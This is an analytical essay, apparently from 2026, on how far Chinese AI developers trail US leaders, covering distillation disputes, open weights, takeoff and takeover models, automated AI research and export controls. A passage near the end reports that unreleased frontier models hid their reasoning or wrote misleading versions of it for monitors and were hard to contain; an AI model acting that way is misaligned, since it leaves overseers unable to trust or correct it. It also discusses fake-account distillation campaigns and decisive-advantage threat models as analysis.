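It is also unclear how much of this was imitation. By mid-2024, before o1 came out, every major developer was publishing research on giving models more computation while they answer, and some of OpenAI's rivals had probably already started on reasoning models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a large training run takes around three months, which would have left DeepSeek little more than five weeks to learn from o1-preview and prepare. DeepSeek seems more likely to have had a head start than to have worked extremely fast.

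The lag also cannot be shorter than a training run. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would need months to train its own version. Leaders also read their rivals' papers and hire their staff, so the spread of ideas reduces everyone's costs without favouring followers very much. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not removed their need for research.

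### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It favours followers more clearly than the spread of ideas does, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. In the simplest version, a developer sends the stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes three further uses. The stronger model can write out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems during reinforcement learning.

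Companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap versions, but the disputes of 2026 were about distillation without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The prompts focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

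According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

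The most prominent accusation was about Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). The administration continued to defend ordinary distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In late September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

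*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers objected that the government had published no evidence for its claims. Some also pointed to Moonshot's own inventions. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes K3's efficiency to a form of attention (the part of the network that relates words to one another) that needs less computation, redesigned connections between layers, and a design that uses a smaller share of the network at a time.

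China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless. It argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't rebut the charge about fake accounts.

Moonshot announced K3 about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, too little time to fully train a model of K3's size. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stages of training. Anthropic's older models are a more plausible source, since the February accusation already included Moonshot. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported one case of illicit distillation from a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This makes the White House's claim more credible but doesn't prove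 it.

K3's weakness in cyber security might be another clue that it was distilled from Claude. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking from them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this explanation for K3's results. But K3 would show the same pattern if its developer had put its limited compute into coding and office work. CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat, concedes that uneven benchmark results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

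### How much distillation contributes

Cleanly measuring the effect of distillation would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the models and the data, so the available estimates are indirect.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Even a third of that would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1, though CNAS claims it would be orders of magnitude larger. The three shares were very unequal. If all the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's came to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 figure. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens, which could make a real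 difference to the later stages of training.

Another approach compares models trained with and without a teacher. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. On graduate-level science questions, these matched models that had used several times as much compute, and on mathematics problems they matched models that had used hundreds of times as much or more. The large difference between the two tests suggests that the gain is partly limited to what the teacher's examples cover. Epoch AI therefore also looked for models that did well on many tests. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method.

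Small models also learn less from distillation. R1 answered 71.5 per cent of the science questions correctly, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters answered 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8 per cent. A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably doesn't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. This agrees fairly well with the factor of two or three that the lag calculation left unexplained. At 14-fold growth a year, a factor of two corresponds to about three months and a factor of three to about five. Without distillation, the Chinese lag might therefore have been eight to thirteen months instead of five to eight. This estimate assumes distillation accounts for the whole factor,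 so it is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

### Open weights

An open-weight release immediately gives other developers the finished model, which they can study, adapt or distil without fake accounts. But the training data and development history can stay secret, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.

The leaders keep their best models closed, so open weights mostly spread abilities among followers. If one Chinese developer distils Claude and publishes the result, its competitors can distil that model. Newcomers benefit most. Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese companies started work on general models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed only about six months to come close to the best open-weight models. Open weights therefore help explain why there are so many followers, but they explain much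 less about how close the best follower is to the leader.

If a leader kept its models private, its rivals could not copy the models' answers and would find it harder to learn which new methods work. In the table below, a private model is one that no outsider can use or test.

| Cause | What the follower gets | How fast | Would it fail if the leader's models were private? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
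| More training compute | Nothing from the leader; it buys its own chips | Months for a training run, longer for new data centres | No |
| Better chips | More computation per dollar | About 1.4-fold a year | No |
| Diminishing returns | A smaller gap on scores with an upper limit | Years | No, but much slower if algorithms stay secret too |
| Published research | Methods | Months | No, if the leader still publishes papers |
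| Staff moves | Know-how, including what failed | As soon as people change jobs, plus a training run | No |
| Proof that a method works | Confidence about where to put effort | Four to nine months for reasoning models | **Mostly**, though news could leak |
| Distillation | The stronger model's answers, reasoning and grades | Data within days, then weeks or months of training | **Yes** |
| Open weights | The finished model | Immediately | **Yes** for the leader's models, no for other followers' |

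## What faster progress does to a lead

Followers have mostly stayed within about half a year of the leader while the frontier gained 14 ECI points a year. If research became a hundred times faster, a half-year lead could amount to fifty years of progress at today's pace. But followers might speed up too and close today's gap in days. The outcome depends on what causes the speed-up and who benefits from it.

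### Kokotajlo's argument

Christiano forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people found this reassuring, because no country gained a decisive strategic advantage during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo accepted the forecast but still saw a 30 per cent or greater chance that a single AI project could gain such an advantage.

He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Most of his examples are weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 would have been far stronger than the entire world of about 1910. A country 30 years ahead of every other country could therefore have taken over the world. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be 3 years to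 0.3 years.

Technology projects often have leads of that length. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb. Kokotajlo also thought an AI project could keep its lead for a few years. Leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster, because people and institutions would stay much the same. Investors or a government could fund the project, so it would not have to sell its discoveries.

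In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's lead falls from a year to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. The lower half of that range is below his own 30-year standard.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. A lead in ideas is the number of discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks, while a lead in time is how long the follower will take to get where the leader is now. A leader that keeps some discoveries to itself can increase its lead in ideas every year. But if everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, the follower can close a given lead in ideas in a tenth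 of the time.

He illustrated this with two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway on-ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows because the front car is always going faster, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The same happens with projects if they all keep all their ideas secret.

Now suppose that 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration comes from a strong wind, representing public research, that blows on both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly, because the wind speeds up the second car before it reaches the place where the first car gained its speed.

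Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years was in the twentieth century. He still thought that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive advantage. When a reader suggested that the power to take over might depend on the lead in ideas, he replied that a model based on ideas might be better than his own.

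### Steady exponential growth

The two kinds of lead are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose the follower is seven months behind, which is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models. Let *A* be a measure of ability that can keep doubling, such as the length of task a model can finish. (The ECI behaves more like the logarithm of such a measure, so a constant ratio in *A* corresponds to a constant gap in points.)

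If ability doubles every *D* months and the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader, the leader doubles its ability *L*/*D* times during the lag. The ratio between them is therefore

*A*(leader)/*A*(follower) = 2^(*L*/*D*).

With a seven-month lag, the ratio is about 2.2 if ability doubles every six months and 128 if it doubles every month.

The effect is already visible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a person would need for the tasks that models can complete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. A leader seven months ahead could once handle tasks twice as long as the follower's, and at the newer pace it can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long (2^(7/4)).

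These ratios assume that the lag stays at seven months when growth speeds up. This is true if each developer speeds up only when it reaches a certain level of ability, since the follower reaches that level seven months later. If both developers instead switch from six-month to one-month doublings on the same day, the ratio stays at 2.2 and the lag falls to a little over a month.

### Growth that feeds on itself

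Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. If more capable AI is also better at improving AI, the percentage rate itself rises. A simple version is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*²,

where *k* is a constant. Doubling *A* doubles the percentage growth rate. Under this equation 1/*A* falls by the same amount *k* every month, until it reaches zero and *A* becomes infinite. With *x* months left before that point, the leader's ability is 1/(*kx*). An identical follower seven months behind has *x* + 7 months left, so its ability is 1/(*k*(*x* + 7)). The ratio is

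(*x* + 7)/*x*.

This value is 1.3 when the leader has 24 months left and 8 when it has one month left. The table compares the two kinds of growth at moments when the leader is improving at the same rate under both.

| Time the leader needs for its next doubling | Ratio under exponential growth | Ratio under self-feeding growth | Months left in the self-feeding case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 1.3 | 24 |
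| 6 months | 2.2 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 3 months | 5.0 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 1 month | 128 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 weeks | 16,384 | 8 | 1 |

The self-feeding case has the smaller ratio in every row because the leader built much of its seven-month lead when growth was slower. The exponential column assumes growth was already this fast for the whole seven months. But the self-feeding ratio rises without limit in the last few weeks. A year before the end it is only 1.6, so a ranking that showed the developers close at that point would be very weak evidence that they would stay close.

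The model assumes that both developers follow the same curve, neither learns from the other, and nothing interrupts the growth. Real growth can't reach infinity, so a shortage of chips or some physical limit would eventually flatten the curve. If it flattens early, the follower reaches the same plateau seven months after the leader, and the leader's advantage disappears unless the leader has already used it.

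### Shared progress

A third model corresponds to Kokotajlo's wind. In it, a leader and a follower each gain 100 ideas a year, and the follower is 58 ideas, or seven months, behind. Then all research speeds up tenfold on the same day. The leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public and 100 secret. The follower gets the same 900 public ideas and, by assumption, finds 50 secret ones of its own, for 950 in total.

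After a year, the gap is 58 + 1,000 − 950 = 108 ideas. At 950 ideas a year, the follower needs about 1.4 months to gain that many, so the lag has fallen by four-fifths even though the gap has nearly doubled.

Most of this fall happens immediately, because on the day of the speed-up the follower needs only 0.7 months to gain 58 ideas. After that, the leader's secrets add about 0.6 months to the lag each year. If the leader kept 30 per cent of its ideas secret instead of 10, and the follower again found half as many secrets of its own, the lag would be 2.9 months after one year and more than seven months again after three years. This fits Kokotajlo's view that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the research could still win a takeoff that lasted several years.

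The most doubtful assumption is that the follower can use a public idea as soon as the leader can. If the follower takes three months to put each one into a trained model, it is always missing another 225 public ideas. The gap after a year is then 333 ideas, and the lag is 4.2 months. Shared progress therefore shortens a lag only as far as copying and training times allow.

### When AI does the research

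A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI, and the improved systems then do the next round of research faster. The loop needs no additional chips. Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, have analysed when such a loop would speed up and when it would fade out.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, focused on a number called *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Improvements get harder to find, which lowers *r*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software increases the research effort in proportion. Writing *S* for software efficiency and *R* for total effort, and choosing suitable units, gives

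*S* = *R*^*r* and d*R*/d*t* = *S*, so d*S*/d*t* = *r* × *S*^(2 − 1/*r*).

If *r* is exactly 1, the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. The percentage growth rate falls over time if *r* is below 1 and rises if *r* is above 1. The *kA*² equation is an extreme case, because the exponent approaches 2 only when *r* is very large and improvements barely get harder to find.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, a leader seven months ahead is 2.1 times as capable as the follower when its next doubling takes six months, and 30 times as capable when it takes one month. Both ratios lie between the two columns of the table. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60 per cent, and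 the chance that it would compress more than ten at about 20 per cent. Since *r* could easily be below 1, even full automation may not produce an explosion.

The loop also has to stay within one company to give that company a growing advantage. If the company sells its best AI for research to everyone, its rivals speed up on the same day, as in the shared-progress model. If it first uses that AI privately for some months, its rivals speed up only after building a similar one.

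*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional history of the near future by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes such a race. Its leading company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By autumn 2027, its AI systems make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and a Chinese project that stole an earlier model is two months behind. At roughly 50 times the normal pace, a two-month lead equals about eight years of ordinary progress.

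Eight years is not enough by Kokotajlo's original standard of 30 years of progress. To meet that standard, research would have to run 180 times as fast as usual during a two-month lead, or about 51 times as fast during a seven-month lead. However, he based the 30-year figure on ships and armies, and an equivalent lead in software may give more or less power.

### Experiments need computing power

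The Forethought equation leaves out experiments. Researchers usually have to test an idea by training a model with it, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Economists often describe such limits with a formula that combines two inputs. With *L* for research labour and *C* for computing power, both set to 1 today, the speed of research is

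*Y* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The number *ρ* describes how easily one input can replace the other, and a more negative *ρ* makes replacement harder. If *ρ* is negative and *L* grows without limit while *C* stays at 1, the speed of research approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/*ρ*).

| *ρ* | Highest possible speed-up | Ordinary progress in a seven-month lead at that speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 times | 1.2 years |
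| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 3.3 years |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 19 years |

A seven-month lead doesn't reach Kokotajlo's 30 years in any of these rows. But a small change in *ρ* changes the result a lot, and nobody has measured *ρ* well for AI research. Davidson (2025) argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the ceiling is probably high. Abundant AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and stop failing ones early. These savings have limits, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

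Readers of an essay by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed a similar limit on the value of AI-written code. If a researcher spends half their time on work that code can't replace, even free, instant code would at most double their output. An engineer can therefore write eight times as much code without getting eight times as much research done. One reader reported testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

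Anthropic has described a future in which AI fully improves itself and only computing power limits the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The companies with the most chips would then improve fastest. Two companies with similar data centres could stay close even after human researchers were no longer needed, while a follower with a tenth of the chips would probably fall further behind.

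### How much AI research is automated

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to track this from outside. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises.

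*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. By August Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of it entirely alone.

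A company's own model is not an impartial measure of its own importance, but the rise since February is too large to dismiss. The share is also a poor measure of how much faster research has become. If all tasks used to take equally long, and the 26 per cent led by Claude now took no time while the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

Choosing what to do next is harder to automate than carrying out a given task. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reported that Claude matched the researchers' judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

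METR then tried to measure the overall effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

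Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would put the pace without AI's help at only about 1.2 times the earlier one. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

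When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. If Anthropic were improving at 1.9 times the old pace and a rival at only 1.4 times, the rival's forward-looking lag would grow by more than four months every year. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so at least one rival must have kept up. METR said the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

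In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that this pace is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement (RSI) in less than a year. METR was more cautious, calling its own estimate highly uncertain. Bot Mutiny reported that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so Lorica thought it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

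AI therefore takes part in most of the research at Anthropic, though people still lead most of it. Doubling the pace of research is enough to matter for a lead, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. That would happen only if further improvements in AI raised the pace faster than new ideas became harder to find.

### The speed-up of 2024 as a test

AI progress has already sped up once in recent years. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the highest ECI scores and got the best fit with the bend at 8 April 2024. The highest scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The 90 per cent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The more recent analysis separates reasoning models from earlier ones, so it puts the change in September 2024, with rates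 of 6 and 14 points a year.

The gains may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in mathematics and programming, but not on the fourth, which was based on WeirdML. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted new scores best, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so we can't tell from these data whether growth has become self-reinforcing.

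AI systems doing research probably did not cause this speed-up. Matheus Popst argued that it came at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help people at the leading companies. He thought it might be temporary, because the companies had started to scale up new training methods from a very low base. Reasoning models may not fully explain the speed-up either, since *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that it began months before the first of them.

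Whatever its cause, the speed-up shows how a lag changes when progress gets faster. If Chinese developers always needed the same number of months to match an American model, their gap in points should have grown in proportion to the pace of progress. If the new methods had reached everyone at once, the gap in points should have stayed the same and the lag in months should have shrunk.

The figures below come from Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026. The delay is the average time Chinese developers took to match each new American record. The earlier group covers four records set between February and June 2024, and the later group covers ten set between September 2024 and February 2026. The gap is the average difference between the two countries' best models, starting in May 2024.

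| | Before September 2024 | After | Expected if the lag stayed fixed | Expected if the gap stayed fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay in months | 5.6 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Gap in ECI points | 4.4 | 6.2 in the first year, 7.7 in the second | 10.3 | 4.4 |

The lag in months rose by only about a sixth, while the gap in points grew by roughly 40 per cent in the first year and 75 per cent in the second. If the speed-up had reached both countries at once, the lag should have fallen below two and a half months instead of rising.

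The gap in task length also grew. In METR's measurements, which Epoch AI lists, OpenAI's o1 could handle tasks 1.5 times as long as DeepSeek-R1's when R1 came out in January 2025 (39 minutes against 27). When Kimi K2 Thinking came out that November, GPT-5 could handle tasks 2.5 times as long (137 minutes against 54). The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, and R1 was an unusually close follower.

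The result depends on which date marks the change in speed. If it is April 2024, GPT-4 is almost the only frontier model in the earlier period. Chinese developers took 18 months to match it, and after April the average delay was 6.2 months. The gap in points fell much less, from 9.2 to 6.6, so with this date the gap was steadier than the delay. But Chinese companies had only just begun to build large language models in 2023, and most would have done much of their catching up even if American progress had not changed speed. September is the better dividing line for this test, although four records are a small sample and Chinese developers matched all four only after the reasoning models had appeared.

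Leaving out the newest American models also makes the later delay look too short. Chinese developers had not matched GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5 by mid-August, and the delay for each model can be counted only once they do.

We would expect a fixed lag if followers have to study a new method and then spend months on their own training run. If the lag stayed at 6.5 months through a tenfold speed-up, it would equal more than five years of progress at today's pace. But the 2024 speed-up changed the methods without making training runs much shorter. If AI also made copying and training ten times as fast, the lag could shrink to a few weeks, and the follower would be no further behind in ability than it is now.

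## What could stop followers from catching up

Between 2023 and 2026, leaders sold access to nearly all their best models, followers found enough chips to train their own, and no government merged the leading projects. Some of those conditions began to change in 2026.

### Models kept for internal use

A developer that keeps its best model to itself prevents rivals from training on the model's answers. Such training, called distillation, may have saved Chinese developers as much as three to five months so far. Outsiders also can't test the model, so public rankings understate the developer's lead.

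If a leader uses each new model privately for *h* months before releasing it, and its followers release theirs immediately, the true lag is the public lag plus *h*. With six months of private use, a public lag of six months would mean a true lag of a year, and at the frontier's recent pace, the public gap would understate the leader's advantage by about 7 ECI points. If task lengths double every four months, the leader's best model could then handle tasks eight times as long as the follower's could, while the leader's best public model could handle tasks only 2.8 times as long.

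*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe these models can be sold safely. Some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

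Mills didn't say how much more powerful the models are, so outsiders can't convert the hidden lead into months. But two results in mathematics support the claim. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. Since both companies have such models, the hidden progress probably increases their lead over everyone else more than it increases the gap between the two of them.

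The hidden lead may also be less useful than it looks. Mills's sources described the models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If a company can't trust its strongest model, it can't safely let that model run its research, which is the use that would otherwise extend its lead the most.

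Secrecy also costs money, because a model without customers earns nothing directly and a leader needs revenue to buy chips for the next one. Mills described a possible way around this, in which companies keep the model to themselves but sell products built on it for business, science and mathematics.

OpenAI tried a different compromise with GPT-6 Astra. It judged that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cyber security in its safety framework, and released it in September with safeguards that block advanced tasks such as writing a demonstration attack. It planned to loosen those limits later for defenders through its Daybreak programme. A rival that distils the public version can copy its skill at ordinary programming but will learn much less about attacks.

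### How long rivals took to match Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far of a developer holding back a leading model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in general ability with GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, with a 90 per cent interval of 158 to 166, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 in Epoch AI's September data. Those data use a later version of the index, which raised Claude Fable 5's score by about 2.5 points. If Mythos Preview gained as much, it would score about 163.5, still within GPT-5.5 Pro's interval of 159.0 to 164.9. OpenAI took 58 days to catch up, counting from 24 February,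 when Anthropic's staff first had a version of Mythos Preview.

OpenAI took longer to match Mythos Preview in cyber security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them about turning known flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5). Some observers had called the two models equal because several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the first comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because the companies in Project Glasswing reported many more flaws than usual but were also spending far more on the search.

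Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack on Cooling Tower, one of UK AISI's simulated networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By September, OpenAI had at least caught up on ExploitBench, where GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI also tested Astra on flaws that were at most three months old, to reduce the chance that the model had seen them in training. Astra scored 39.0 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

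Other developers were slower. In mid-August, Google's best model scored 157.1 on the ECI, xAI's 156.2 and Meta's 155.2. Google caught up by October with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166. The best Chinese models were Kimi K3 at 157.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 155.2. Even the top of K3's interval, 159.7, is below 161.

| Developer | First model to match Mythos Preview in general ability | Time after 7 April 2026 |
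| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 16 days |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 4 to 7 months |
| xAI | None by mid-August | More than 4 months |
| Meta | None by mid-August | More than 4 months |
| Chinese developers | None by mid-August | More than 4 months |

The Chinese lag in cyber security was clearer still, given K3's poor results in the government tests. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was an estimated six to seven months behind the best closed models in this field. Mythos Preview was about six months old by then, so the estimate doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had matched it.

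Most forecasts of when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview's general ability put the date in the winter. scaling01 used each company's own trend to predict that Moonshot would reach 161 points on 23 December and Z.ai on 31 December, between eight and nine months after the announcement. The trend for all Chinese frontier models gave March 2027. *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) describes a similar disagreement about Claude Fable 5. Elon Musk predicted a Chinese equivalent in the first quarter of 2027, and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long".

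Since late 2024, Chinese developers have matched American records in four to nine months, so a delay of eight to eleven months would be at or above the top of that range. Holding Mythos Preview back may have contributed, but so may the size of the advance. The restriction was also short, since Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, giving rivals something similar to copy.

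OpenAI matched the model too quickly for GPT-5.5 Pro to have depended on anything the company learned from the April announcement, since a large training run takes around three months. Holding a model back therefore does little to slow a rival with similar chips and staff, and mainly hurts followers that rely on copying.

Mythos Preview also shows how a hidden model can distort a trend. With it included, scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, compared with 18.1 without it.

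### Government limits on access

A government can close a model to foreign rivals even if its developer wants to sell it. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it had to shut off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and said AI companies might now need ways to check their users' nationality.

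An order like this makes distillation harder, but it also deprives the leader of customers and some of its own researchers. After the shutdown, customers were using Fable 5 again that summer and its successor by September.

Restricting a few American models also does less when others are nearly as good. Lawfare argued that open-weight models are already very useful for cyber attacks, citing a test in which an earlier Kimi model competed well with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured tasks. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If the lag is four to seven months, a restriction can keep a new ability out of general circulation for roughly that long.

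China could close its models too. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes several scenarios for how Beijing might react to models this strong. In one, Z.ai releases a powerful open-weight model, and China then starts to check new models for cyber abilities before licensing them. In another, Beijing sets up its own version of Project Glasswing. Either policy could deprive newer Chinese companies of the open-weight models they have built on and hide how far Chinese developers had progressed.

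### Chips and export controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI, and the world would be bipolar. He thought that balance might not last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. That unipolar world might be temporary, but the lead could become durable because AI can help build better AI.

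Amodei did not think R1 showed that the controls had failed. He thought DeepSeek's chips were a mix of ones the United States had not yet banned, ones that had reached China before a ban, and some that were probably smuggled. His company competes with DeepSeek, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. In his "unipolar" world, several American companies and a number of allied governments would share the lead, rather than one actor being in command.

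The United States introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Since then, it has both tightened and loosened them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The decision did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

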